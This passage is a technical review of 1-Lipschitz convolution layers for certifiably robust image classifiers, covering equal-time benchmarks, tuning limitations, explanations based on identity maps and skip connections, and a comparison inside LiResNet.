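| SOC | 66.3 (M) | 34.9 (M) | 21.2 (M) | 78.4 (M) |
| CPL | 65.2 (L) | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) | 82.4 (M) |
| LOT | 64.6 (S) | 32.5 (S) | 21.9 (S) | 79.6 (S) |
| SLL | 62.8 (M) | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) | 78.0 (M) |
| AOL | 61.5 (L) | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) | 79.9 (M) |
| BCOP | 61.5 (L) | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) | 80.1 (M) |
| Cayley | 61.1 (S) | 30.5 (S, M) | 19.5 (S) | 75.8 (S) |

On both CIFAR datasets, SOC has the highest certified accuracy, followed by CPL and LOT. The other four are close together, especially AOL, BCOP and Cayley on CIFAR-10, which are within half a percentage point of each other. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT leads although its network has only about 6 million parameters, and AOL is third. The ranking by clean accuracy is similar, but Cayley ranks slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, for example, its best clean accuracy is 74.4%, compared with 73.7% for AOL.

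CPL leads clearly on Imagenette, while SOC drops to fifth. The LOT score in that column comes from *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the comparison and adds the 10-hour and 24-hour LOT results missing from the 2024 appendix. LOT ran only at size S on this dataset, where its 79.6 is second to CPL's 80.8.

Something other than speed must have held SOC back on large images. Prach and colleagues connect its weak result on Imagenette with image size. AOL, BCOP, CPL and SLL constrain the kernel directly, which takes little computation relative to the convolution when images are large, while SOC's additional convolutions still take a lot. But the epoch counts don't support this as an explanation of why SOC fell behind CPL. At size M, SOC had 39% as many epochs as CPL on CIFAR but 63% as many on Imagenette, so its speed disadvantage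 was smaller on Imagenette. LOT at size S also scored almost 5 points more than SOC with a third as many epochs.

SLL ranks fourth on CIFAR-10, joint last on CIFAR-100 and second to last on Tiny ImageNet, which fits the paper's suggestion that it gets worse as the number of classes grows. However, SLL is also second to last on Imagenette, which has only ten classes.

The ranking of layer types on CIFAR-10 is quite different from the one in the original papers. This table compares the two rankings, using the corrected score for SLL.

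| Layer | Published CRA (parameters) | Best CRA after 24 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 64.8 (236M) | 62.8 | −2.0 |
| CPL | 64.4 (236M) | 65.2 | +0.8 |
| LOT | 64.4 (27M) | 64.6 | +0.2 |
| AOL | 64.0 (136M) | 61.5 | −2.5 |
| SOC | 61.9 (24M) | 66.3 | +4.4 |
| Cayley | 59.1 (2M) | 61.1 | +2.0 |
| BCOP | 58.2 (2M) | 61.5 | +3.3 |

The three oldest layers, BCOP, Cayley and SOC, all gained certified accuracy. SOC rose from fifth place to first, and SLL fell from first to fourth. Much of the apparent progress between 2019 and 2023 therefore came from larger networks and other changes in training. Under equal conditions, the gap between the best and worst layers shrank from 6.6 to 5.2 points.

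### Shorter budgets and larger networks

After two hours of training, CPL had the highest CRA on both CIFAR datasets. Its best CIFAR-10 network reached 61.6, more than AOL, BCOP or Cayley reached in 24 hours at any network size. SOC reached 60.3 in two hours and had overtaken CPL by ten hours, with 66.0 against 64.7. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT and AOL were ahead after two hours, at 18.2 and 18.1, and SOC was fifth at 15.7.

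Longer training changed the results most on Imagenette. After two hours, the best scores ranged from 73.5 for CPL to 15.6 for BCOP. After 24 hours, BCOP ranked second, and all seven layers were within 7 points of each other.

The effect of network size also depends on training time. The table shows CRA on CIFAR-10 after 2, 10 and 24 hours for the two larger sizes.

| Layer | Size M | Size L |
|---|---|---|
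| SOC | 60.3 / 66.0 / 66.3 | 46.2 / 60.8 / 65.4 |
| CPL | 61.6 / 64.7 / 65.1 | 59.1 / 64.5 / 65.2 |
| SLL | 57.4 / 61.5 / 62.8 | 38.9 / 60.0 / 62.3 |
| AOL | 57.0 / 60.7 / 61.0 | 51.4 / 59.0 / 61.5 |
| Cayley | 55.8 / 60.2 / 61.0 | 45.9 / 57.0 / 60.1 |
| BCOP | 57.9 / 59.9 / 60.5 | 52.5 / 59.7 / 61.5 |
| LOT | 45.7 / 54.7 / 58.7 | – |

Across the four datasets, a layer trained successfully at both sizes for 24 hours in 22 cases, and the M network had higher certified accuracy than the L network in 18 of them. L networks are larger and complete fewer epochs in the same time, and many were still improving when training ended. SOC's L network was 14.1 points behind its M network after two hours, 5.2 after ten and 0.9 after 24. M gained only 0.3 points in the last 14 hours, while L gained 4.6. With several days of training, L would probably have had the higher certified accuracy.

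The ranking of the layers also depends on network size. On CIFAR-10, LOT is the best layer at sizes XS and S, where it leads SOC by about 2 points, but at size M it is the worst of the seven because it had time for so few epochs. Of the three leading layers, CPL depends least on size. Its scores across the four sizes range from 62.5 to 65.2, while SOC's range from 61.3 to 66.3.

Prach and colleagues also tried 1 × 1 kernels on CIFAR-10, but the faster epochs almost never made up for having fewer parameters. CPL's best score after 24 hours was 61.1, more than 4 points above any other layer's, while SOC and LOT fell to 55.9 and 54.9. SOC, which led in the main experiment, therefore does not lead on every network, even on the same dataset.

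### No error bars, and some failed runs

Prach and colleagues report each score as a single value, without error bars or averages over repeated runs. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a CRA near 65% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of test images alone. The random initial weights and order of training images add more variation.

The results give some indication of how much accuracy can vary between runs. Between 2 and 10 hours, CPL's CRA on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.5 points at size XS and by 3.1 at size M. At size S it was 61.1 after both 2 and 10 hours, then 64.2 after 24, so the ten-hour run was probably about 2 points below what the layer normally achieves. If single runs can be off by that much, the results cannot settle the order of SOC, CPL and LOT on CIFAR-10, which are within 1.7 points of each other. The 5.2-point gap between SOC and Cayley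 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some runs failed. On CIFAR-100, the CPL network of size S reached a CRA of 29.8 in two hours, but the 10-hour and 24-hour runs ended at 1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 100 classes. The main paper leaves the table cells for these two runs empty. Repeating such runs with different random seeds evidently did not always help. With 1 × 1 kernels, five of the eight CPL and SLL networks failed in the 24-hour runs.

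BCOP's L network did not learn on Imagenette. Its accuracy and CRA are both 9.8% at every budget, as happens when a network assigns the same class to every image by a wide margin. The search chose a learning rate of 0.07, at least 35 times the rate for the two smaller BCOP networks. Most likely all 12 trials failed and the search picked one arbitrarily.

### Weak points in the tuning

A random search with 16 trials can miss good learning rates. Many of the best learning rates for CPL, SLL and SOC were between 0.05 and 0.1. Prach and colleagues searched on a logarithmic scale, where that interval covers a tenth of the range, so the chance that all 16 trials miss it is 0.9¹⁶, or nearly one in five.

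The search may have produced a poor learning rate for SOC's S network on CIFAR-10. With a rate of 0.02, the network scored 53.2 after two hours of training, less than both the smaller XS network (55.1) and the larger M network (60.3). On CIFAR-100, where the rate was 0.09, S scored higher than both XS and M. SOC's L network on CIFAR-10 also trained with a rate of 0.02, so SOC's best score could be an underestimate.

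In a few cases the best learning rate was at the edge of the search range. On Tiny ImageNet, it was about 0.1 for CPL's XS network and about 0.0001 for BCOP's L network. A wider search might have improved these scores.

Reusing the two-hour settings for longer runs is another compromise, though tuning with 24-hour runs would have taken twelve times as long. LOT's M network, for example, used a CIFAR learning rate chosen from 11-epoch runs to train for about 130 epochs. The rate that gives the fastest start does not necessarily give the best final result. It can also be too high for a long run, which may be why CPL failed on CIFAR-100 only at the longer budgets.

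CPL was also at a disadvantage because its paper does not specify how to initialize the weights. Prach and colleagues had no code from CPL's designers to consult, so they used SLL's initialization. CPL still did well, but its designers might have obtained different results.

Some choices were the same for every layer type but may suit some types better than others. The appendix lists depth, batch size, optimizer, initialization and data augmentation as open questions. Prach and colleagues expected that larger batches could improve the scores of layers with compute-intensive parameter transformations, such as BCOP, Cayley and LOT, if the GPU had enough memory.

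The ranking also applies only to a radius of 36/255, on which the offset, the search and the reported CRA are all based. The comparison gives no scores at 72/255, 108/255 or 1. In the published results, CPL XL roughly matched AOL Large at 36/255 but fell far behind it at larger radii. A user who needs larger certified radii cannot assume that SOC or CPL would still be ahead.

### How much of the ranking is speed

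The number of epochs that fit in a given training time depends on both a layer's mathematics and how efficiently it is programmed. Prach and colleagues mostly built on code that the layers' designers had published. More efficient code could therefore raise a layer's certified accuracy without any change to its mathematics.

Prach and colleagues considered whether slow layers do worse because they complete fewer epochs, and concluded that their experiments do not support this, since SOC and LOT are relatively slow but among the best. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* cites the same comparison as evidence that a slow implementation leads to worse results in practice. The two conclusions are compatible if SOC and LOT have advantages that outweigh their slowness, and they would presumably score higher if they were faster. Of the 27 networks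 that Prach and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 3 × 3 kernels, 26 did better with 24 hours of training than with 10.

Their tables allow a rough comparison by epochs instead of hours. For each layer, the table below shows the size M run on CIFAR-10 whose number of epochs is closest to a few hundred.

| Layer | Budget | Epochs | CRA 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 2 hours | 522 | 61.6 |
| SOC | 2 hours | 201 | 60.3 |
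| Cayley | 10 hours | 350 | 60.2 |
| BCOP | 10 hours | 470 | 59.9 |
| LOT | 24 hours | 132 | 58.7 |
| SLL | 2 hours | 353 | 57.4 |
| AOL | 2 hours | 367 | 57.0 |

Cayley, which came last in the 24-hour ranking, is about 3 points ahead of SLL and AOL here with almost the same number of epochs. LOT also beats both of them, with little more than a third as many epochs. At size S, where LOT had time for about 820 epochs in 24 hours, it scored 64.6, while CPL scored 61.1 after 797 epochs. If anything, the tuning should have favoured the fast layers in these comparisons, because their runs were exactly as long as the tuning trials. Speed therefore explains much of AOL's and SLL's position in the 24-hour ranking, and LOT learns more per epoch than its results at size M suggest.

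BCOP is the obvious candidate for faster code, because AOC's code builds the same kind of kernel with about an eighth of the overhead in large batches. At size M, BCOP gained 0.6 points when training time rose from 10 to 24 hours, which allowed 2.4 times as many epochs. At that rate, even a fivefold increase in speed would add only about a point. BCOP would then pass AOL and Cayley at this size but stay well behind CPL. It could gain more at size L, where the network had completed fewer than 300 epochs after 24 hours and was still improving.

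The AOC paper reports a CRA of 64.3 on CIFAR-10 for a network with 41 million parameters, 6 points above the original BCOP result. It attributes the gain to the faster code, which allowed larger batches and a larger network. The score is also 2.8 points above BCOP's best in the equal-time comparison. However, the architecture and loss settings were different, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to speed.

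LOT could also be made faster with the Fourier shortcut that Cayley uses, which might nearly double the number of epochs it completes in the same time. LOT's M network gained 4 points on CIFAR-10 between 10 and 24 hours of training, so a faster version could be considerably more accurate.

### The recommendations, and Prach's later view

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it combines high certified accuracy with low computing requirements, and they consider it the most promising layer for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC for users with plenty of computing power and no tight time limits, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed is crucial, because both run as fast as an ordinary convolution after training.

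CPL has the strongest case. It is among the top four on every dataset, needs the least training time, and its lead on Imagenette is the largest any layer has on any dataset. SOC beats CPL by 0.9 to 1.7 points on the other three datasets, but with only one run per network, these differences aren't firmly established. AOL seems a safer choice than BCOP. They are level on CIFAR-10 and almost level on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but AOL is nearly 4 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet and trains several times faster on small images.

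In the thesis, Prach repeats the main recommendations but also concludes that the choice of layer does not seem to matter much, because the layers reach fairly similar certified robust accuracy (CRA) despite large differences in approach and computing requirements. Prach considers constructing 1-Lipschitz linear layers a solved problem and advises researchers to work on other parts of the network and its training.

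One argument for this view is that all seven layers have comparable expressive power. According to the appendix, they should therefore reach comparable accuracy if trained to convergence, but the loss falls so slowly that this is rarely practical. Prach later trained a CPL version of the same network for up to 30,000 epochs and found that the gains from longer training flattened out. Fast layers would reach this plateau first, and slow ones could then catch up.

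The results at size S only partly support this. BCOP completed about 1,500 epochs on CIFAR-10 in 24 hours and reached 59.3, gaining only 0.2 points in the last 14 hours. LOT scored more than 5 points higher after about half as many epochs. Unless BCOP's settings were unsuitable for long runs, more training time alone would not have closed that gap.

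## Why some layers train better than others

The seven layers in the equal-time comparison have comparable expressive power, so the gaps between them probably arise in training. Overfitting is an unlikely cause. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* observes that in 1-Lipschitz networks, fitting the training data generally seems harder than generalizing to new images.

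The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* suggests that the main factor in how well a layer trains is how easily it can represent the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC have a term that passes the input straight through, and according to the appendix they generally do best. AOL and LOT lack this term but start training close to the identity, and they come next. BCOP and Cayley have neither advantage and come last.

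The word "easily" matters here, because BCOP and Cayley can represent the identity too. Cayley's formula gives it when all the parameters are zero. A 3 × 3 BCOP kernel gives it when $H=I$ and the projectors in each direction complement each other, since

$$[\,P \;\; I-P\,]\;\square\;[\,I-P \;\; P\,]=[\,0 \;\; I \;\; 0\,].$$

Random parameters are very unlikely to match this way, so the layers differ in how much of their parameter space lies near the identity and in where training starts.

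### How MaxMin can shrink the margins

The proposed mechanism involves the batch variance, which measures how widely a layer's activations are spread. An orthogonal layer leaves this variance unchanged. MaxMin can reduce it because, although it preserves the length of each activation vector, it can bring two vectors closer together. For example, it turns both (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (3, 1).

A second MaxMin right after the first changes nothing, because the pairs are already sorted. An identity layer between the two therefore does no harm. A layer that mixes the channels creates new unsorted pairs, so the next MaxMin can again bring the activations closer together.

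In a calculation for wide layers with random orthogonal weights and unrelated inputs, the first MaxMin removes 32% of the variance, and each later one removes a smaller share. After 25 layers, about 4% remains, so the activations of two images are about a fifth as far apart as at the start. With identity layers, 68% would remain at any depth, but the network would compute almost nothing, so a useful network needs layers that each change their input a little.

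Later layers cannot restore the lost variance, because a 1-Lipschitz layer never increases it, and this limits the margins. To certify a cat image and a dog image at 36/255, a network needs a margin of at least 0.20 on each, so the cat score minus the dog score must differ by at least 0.40 between the two images. The two score vectors must then be at least 0.40/√2 ≈ 0.28 apart. If the activations at some layer are closer together than that, no choice of weights in the later layers can certify both images.

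Prach and colleagues only presume that this is the mechanism. Trained weights are not random, and a network can learn to keep images of different classes apart. The appendix plots batch variance only for ECO, where it grew, so there is no direct evidence that BCOP and Cayley networks lose more variance than the others.

### Why a loose norm bound leads to the identity

According to the appendix, CPL, SLL and SOC approach the identity almost by accident. Each divides by an upper bound on a norm, and if that bound is too high, the part of the layer that changes the input becomes small.

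SOC is the simplest example of how a loose norm bound restricts a layer. It divides its kernel $L$ by an upper bound on the kernel's norm, then uses the rescaled kernel to compute $x+L\star x+\cdots$. If the bound is four times too high, the rescaled kernel has a norm of 0.25, and the layer can turn a vector by at most 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

SLL computes its bound from row sums of $|WW^\top|$. For a dense layer with 512 × 512 random weights of variance 1 and equal $q_i$, these sums are about 9,700, while the squared spectral norm is about 2,050, so the layer multiplies every direction by a factor between about 0.6 and 1.

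AOL uses the same kind of bound but has no skip term, so the same looseness pushes the layer's output towards zero instead. With these weights, an AOL layer would shrink a typical vector to 23% of its length. This is why AOL depends on a good starting point much more than SLL does.

The argument applies less well to CPL, because its power method approaches the norm from below. But CPL also barely changes most directions if a few singular values dominate. If a direction's singular value is a tenth of the largest, CPL changes that direction by at most 2%.

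According to the appendix, these three layers should tolerate high learning rates because the bounds are tight only for a small part of the parameter space. A step that is too large would often leave a layer close to the identity. The rates selected in tuning on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this: 0.02 to 0.09 for CPL, SLL and SOC, 0.008 to 0.02 for Cayley and 0.001 to 0.007 for BCOP. However, the selected rates for LOT were also high, at 0.02 to 0.08, and learning rates are hard to compare between layers that use their parameters so differently. The tolerance also has limits, since CPL's failed CIFAR-100 runs used a rate of 0.09.

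### The grouping against the scores

The three groups imply an order for 16 pairs of layers, such as CPL above LOT or AOL above Cayley. The table shows how many of these pairs fall in the expected order by best CRA after 24 hours. Random guessing would get about half of them right. The Imagenette row covers only 11 pairs because the original comparison lists no 24-hour result for LOT on that dataset.

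| Dataset | As predicted | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Imagenette | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The grouping works well on CIFAR-10 but hardly better than chance on Imagenette. SLL is the most consistent exception, so a skip term is evidently not enough to put a layer in the top group. LOT beats SLL on CIFAR-10 (64.6 to 62.8), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and AOL beats SLL on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

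The smallest networks (size XS) fit the grouping poorly even on CIFAR-10. The next table shows their results and the number of epochs each layer completed in two hours.

| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CRA after 2 hours | CRA after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 222 | 59.6 | 63.4 |
| CPL | 836 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Cayley | 356 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| SLL | 735 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| AOL | 837 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
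| SOC | 371 | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| BCOP | 127 | 55.0 | 58.5 |

LOT has no skip term but leads at both training budgets. Cayley is ahead of SLL and SOC after two hours, although both overtake it later.

The number of epochs alone cannot explain the ranking. LOT beat CPL with about a quarter as many epochs, and Cayley beat AOL with fewer than half as many. But speed does make it harder to test whether layers close to the identity train better. CPL and SLL are both fast and close to the identity, so a comparison at equal training time cannot separate the two effects.

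### Adding a skip connection to LOT

Xu and colleagues tested skip connections more directly by training LipConvNets with 20 convolutions on CIFAR-10, using either LOT or SOC layers. They trained each version with and without averaging each intermediate layer's output with its input.

| Layer | Skip connection | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | no | 77.16 | 62.14 | 45.78 | 30.95 |
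| LOT | yes | 77.86 | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |
| SOC | no | 76.90 | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |
| SOC | yes | 76.97 | 61.76 | 45.46 | 30.29 |

The skip connection raised LOT's CRA by 1.2 to 1.4 points at every radius. It left SOC's CRA almost unchanged at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.8 points at 108/255. Xu and colleagues suggest that SOC gains nothing because its series, $x+L\star x+\cdots$, already begins like a skip connection.

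LOT improved even though averaging the layer's output $f(x)$ with its input $x$ does not preserve length. If $f(x)$ is perpendicular to $x$, their average is only 0.71 times as long as either. In this network, giving the input an easy path therefore helped more than keeping the layer exactly orthogonal.

The result supports the identity explanation but not necessarily the variance mechanism. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smoother loss, which is easier for gradient descent to follow whether or not the activations keep their spread. When they plotted the loss along two random directions in parameter space, LOT's loss was very uneven without skip connections and much smoother with them. SOC's plots looked similar either way.

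In separate CIFAR-10 runs with a different activation and an extra loss term, SOC lost more certified accuracy with depth than LOT did. Going from 15 to 40 convolutions lowered SOC's CRA at 36/255 from 62.96 to 59.04, despite its built-in skip term. LOT, which had explicit skip connections, fell only from 63.84 to 63.50. Xu and colleagues attribute LOT's advantage to its greater expressiveness, but these runs don't separate the effect of expressiveness from that of the skip connections.

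The ablation covers one architecture and one dataset, and a difference of 1.4 points is not large for a single comparison. Prach and colleagues used no skip connections, so LOT may have been at a disadvantage in the equal-time comparison.

### Do norm-bounded layers lose their gradients?

AOL, CPL and SLL only guarantee that the norm is at most 1, so they can shrink the gradient during backpropagation. Prach and colleagues found no evidence that this makes them train worse than orthogonal layers. CPL is near the top of the ranking. BCOP and Cayley are near the bottom on CIFAR-10, and vanishing gradients cannot be what limits them because both layers preserve the gradient's length.

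The evidence for the norm-bounded layers is weaker because it consists of final scores, not measured gradients. The appendix lists gradients only for the Sandwich layer, where they almost vanished.

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, show that the danger is real for AOL's rescaling. They analysed plain ReLU networks with random initial weights. Ordinary networks avoid vanishing gradients with Kaiming initialization, which chooses the variance of the weights to suit the layer's width. This cannot work with AOL, because the rescaling divides the chosen variance out again. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, Juston and colleagues' formula for the factor by which each layer multiplies the gradient's variance is approximately

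$$\frac{1}{2\left(1+\sqrt{2n/\pi}\right)} .$$

The factor is always below one half and falls as the layer gets wider. With 512 units it is 0.026, so each layer reduces the gradient to about 16% of its length. After ten layers, the gradient would have about a hundred-millionth of its original length. Random biases can keep the variance of the outputs near 1, but they don't stop the gradient from shrinking. Simulations with 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrices showed the same decay.

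These results are consistent with the good scores of AOL and SLL. Juston and colleagues leave residual networks, the form SLL normally takes, to future work. Prach and colleagues initialized AOL near the identity, where $P^\top P$ is close to $I$ and the rescaling shrinks very little. They also used MaxMin, which removes the factor of one half. Prach and Lampert found that AOL's weights end up close to orthogonal during training.

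The vanishing-gradient hypothesis and the identity explanation overlap, because a layer close to the identity preserves gradients as well as the spread of activations. CPL and SLL may do well partly because their skip terms prevent the vanishing gradients that their norm bounds could cause.

### What residual networks can represent

Brau and colleagues say the skip term in CPL and SLL is empirically proven to help, citing the equal-time comparison, and connect this benefit with a theorem from 2025. The comparison supports the claim only indirectly because it doesn't test either layer without the skip term, and the theorem concerns a different question.

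*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* studies networks made of CPL-style blocks with ReLU. It proves that they can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set of inputs, if width and depth are unlimited. The key step is a block that reproduces MaxMin. With $W=(-1,\,1)/\sqrt2$ and no bias, the CPL formula adds $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ to $x_1$ and subtracts it from $x_2$:

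$$(x_1,x_2)\;\mapsto\;\big(\max(x_1,x_2),\,\min(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

Any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so a chain of these blocks can compute it exactly. These piecewise linear functions can approximate every other 1-Lipschitz function. A second theorem fixes the width at three more than the number of inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR image, but adds constrained linear maps between the blocks and still sets no limit on depth.

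The theorem explains why ReLU inside a residual block does not limit CPL the way it limits a plain network. It cannot explain why CPL trains better than Cayley, because it shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them in 24 hours or in a network of 25 layers. Anil and colleagues had also already proved this approximation property for plain networks with norm-constrained weights and GroupSort, a family of sorting activations that includes MaxMin.

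It does not fully cover practical classifiers either. The first theorem limits only the network as a whole, while existing implementations also restrict the first linear map to a norm of 1. When there are several outputs, as in image classification, the proof allows networks that are not 1-Lipschitz.

### The missing experiment

No experiment in the comparison varies the initialization alone. The appendix calls initialization very important but leaves it to future work. LOT's near-identity start may also help for a purely numerical reason, since its Newton steps can fail on the badly conditioned matrices that random initialization produces.

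A direct test would be to initialize BCOP and Cayley near the identity and AOL and LOT far from it, then measure the batch variance and the gradients at several depths. Putting the layers into a network with its own skip connections is a less direct test, because it gives every layer the advantage built into CPL, SLL and SOC. The ranking changes in LiResNet, which has such connections, but its loss and training data also differ.

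## Swapping layers inside a stronger training recipe

Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant inside LiResNet, using the same loss and the same generated images for each. Every network trained for the same number of epochs, regardless of how long that took. At a radius of 36/255, the certified accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, and their order differed from that in the equal-time comparison. One of the seven was BRO, their own new method, so the tuning and the treatment of the other six also need checking.

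### The host network and its unequal backbones

LiResNet starts with one convolution that turns the image into 512 channels. Its backbone is normally twelve 3 × 3 convolutions that keep the number of channels fixed. The network then shrinks the backbone's output, flattens it into a vector and passes it through eight dense layers of 2,048 units before computing the class scores. These dense layers use Cholesky orthogonalization. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) added them in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* to give the network more capacity, because Lipschitz networks tend to underfit.

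Lai and colleagues changed only the backbone, replacing its convolutions with LOT, Cayley, Cholesky, SLL, SOC or BRO layers. The original convolutions are unconstrained, and the loss discourages large norms, an approach they call Lipschitz regularization. Cholesky orthogonalization normally applies to dense layers, but they seem to have applied it at each frequency, as Cayley and LOT do. They trained each network for 800 epochs with their own logit annealing loss, on batches of 256 real and 768 generated images.

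Some layer types needed too much memory for the full backbone of twelve convolutions. The runs used two GPUs with 48 GB each, and each GPU had to hold all the parameter transformations. Lai and colleagues therefore cut the backbone to six convolutions for Cayley and Cholesky and to two for LOT. BRO kept all twelve. Its parameter matrix had half as many columns as rows, so each convolution had half as many parameters as with the other layer types.

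The networks range from 59 to 83 million parameters, of which about 55 million belong to parts that all seven have in common. In the largest network, the layers under test are twelve 3 × 3 convolutions with 512 channels. Each has about 2.4 million weights, for a total of 28 million. In the LOT network, the layer under test supplies less than 5 million of the 59 million parameters. Swapping the layer type therefore affects only part of the network, which may be one reason the scores are so close.

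### Two groups about a point apart

Each cell in the last four columns gives the CIFAR-10 score first and the CIFAR-100 score second.

| Backbone | Convolutions | Parameters | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2 / 61.6 | 78.3 / 49.1 | 67.4 / 37.7 | 54.5 / 27.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 / 60.9 | 78.2 / 48.9 | 67.0 / 37.6 | 54.1 / 27.8 |
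| Regularization | 12 | 83M | 86.7 / 61.1 | 78.1 / 48.9 | 67.0 / 37.5 | 54.2 / 27.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 / 61.1 | 77.7 / 48.7 | 66.9 / 37.8 | 54.3 / 27.5 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 / 59.4 | 76.8 / 47.6 | 66.0 / 36.6 | 53.3 / 27.0 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 / 59.4 | 76.6 / 47.4 | 65.7 / 36.8 | 53.3 / 26.9 |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 / 59.4 | 76.4 / 47.6 | 65.1 / 36.6 | 52.2 / 26.3 |

BRO, SOC, regularization and Cayley beat SLL, Cholesky and LOT on both datasets, in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at every radius. At 36/255, certified accuracy ranges from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100. The gap between the two groups at this radius is 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, while the top four are within 0.6 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

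Lai and colleagues conclude that BRO is the best choice overall. It has the highest score at every radius on CIFAR-10, but its lead over SOC at 36/255 is only ten of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 it leads by twenty images at 36/255, but Cayley leads at 72/255 and SOC at 108/255, where BRO is fourth. The four methods are effectively tied on accuracy, but BRO used 15 million fewer parameters than SOC or regularization, and a backbone twice as deep as was feasible with Cayley.

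The table includes two pairs of equally sized networks. The Cayley and Cholesky networks each had six convolutions and 68 million parameters, and Cayley's CRA at 36/255 was 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. The SOC and SLL networks each had twelve convolutions and 83 million parameters, and SOC's CRA was higher by 1.4 and 1.3 points. These pairs are the study's best evidence that the layer type itself matters, with an effect of a little over one point.

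### Few repeats and one set of hyperparameters

Lai and colleagues average their main results over three runs, but they do not say whether they repeated the comparison of seven layer types, and they give no error bars. A smaller BRO network appears twice in their paper, with scores that differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points depending on the radius, which gives a rough idea of the variation. If that is typical, the differences within the upper group are too small to rank those layers, but a gap of a full point between the groups is probably real.

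The tie between BRO and regularization also held in a separate experiment without generated images or the logit annealing loss, this time averaged over three runs. The CRA at 36/255 was 70.2 for BRO and 69.8 for regularization on CIFAR-10, and 40.2 for both on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues also list all seven backbones in *LipNeXt*, but they copied the scores from Lai and colleagues, so their table is not a replication.

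Nearly all the networks shared the same settings instead of being tuned individually. All seven used a learning rate of 0.001 and NAdam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. These settings mostly come from the recipe for the original LiResNet, so they were designed around regularization. Prach and colleagues found that the best learning rates differed more than tenfold between some layers. Their optimizer did not adapt its steps, so such differences may matter less here, but a single rate can still suit some layers better than others.

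Lai and colleagues chose the loss settings on a small LipConvNet for CIFAR-100, without generated images, and kept them for the other networks to save computation. They gave BRO some extra tuning by trying several numbers of columns for its parameter matrix. These choices don't seem to bias the comparison seriously towards BRO, and SOC and Cayley did almost as well with settings that weren't tuned for them. However, SLL, Cholesky and LOT might make up some of their deficit if they were tuned separately.

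### Why Cayley rises and LOT falls

Four layers appear in both comparisons. The next table compares their CRA at 36/255 in LiResNet with the best score each reached in 24 hours under the equal-time rule.

| Layer | CIFAR-10, equal time | CIFAR-10, LiResNet | CIFAR-100, equal time | CIFAR-100, LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 78.2 | 34.9 | 48.9 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 76.4 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 76.8 | 30.5 | 47.6 |
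| Cayley | 61.1 | 77.7 | 30.5 | 48.7 |

SOC still ranks first. Cayley, which was last of seven on CIFAR-10 under the equal-time rule, is now half a point behind SOC, while LOT has dropped from third of seven to last. The gap between the best and worst of these four layers shrinks from 5.2 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4 to 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The LiResNet comparison omits AOL, BCOP and CPL, the layer Prach and colleagues recommended overall.

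Having no time limit helps Cayley. In the equal-time comparison, it was already close to SOC and ahead of SLL when the epoch counts were roughly matched. But the number of epochs cannot be the whole explanation, because in the smallest network Cayley had time for more than 4,000 epochs in 24 hours and still finished 1.5 points behind SLL.

LiResNet's skip connections may have helped as well, because they could give Cayley the easy route to the identity that it otherwise lacks. They add the identity to the kernel itself, so that the layer works with

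$$I+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt B}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the free kernel, $B$ the number of backbone layers and $\alpha$ a learned number. Lai and colleagues describe this step for BRO, where it comes before the reflection formula. They do not state whether they kept it for the other replacements.

If the host network's skip connections affected the result, their effect would have differed between layer types. Cayley's formula subtracts the transpose of its parameters, so the added identity cancels out and only the factor $\alpha/\sqrt B$ remains (about 0.41 for six layers and $\alpha=1$). This factor shrinks the parameters, which moves the layer closer to the identity. LOT already starts near the identity, so it would gain little, and SLL already has its own skip term. Skip connections in the host network should therefore help Cayley most. This fits the result, but no run without them exists to confirm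 it.

LOT's fall is easier to explain, since its network has only two convolutions instead of twelve. The result shows what LOT can achieve in this design on a 48 GB GPU, but it is weak evidence of how well the layer trains when memory allows a full backbone.

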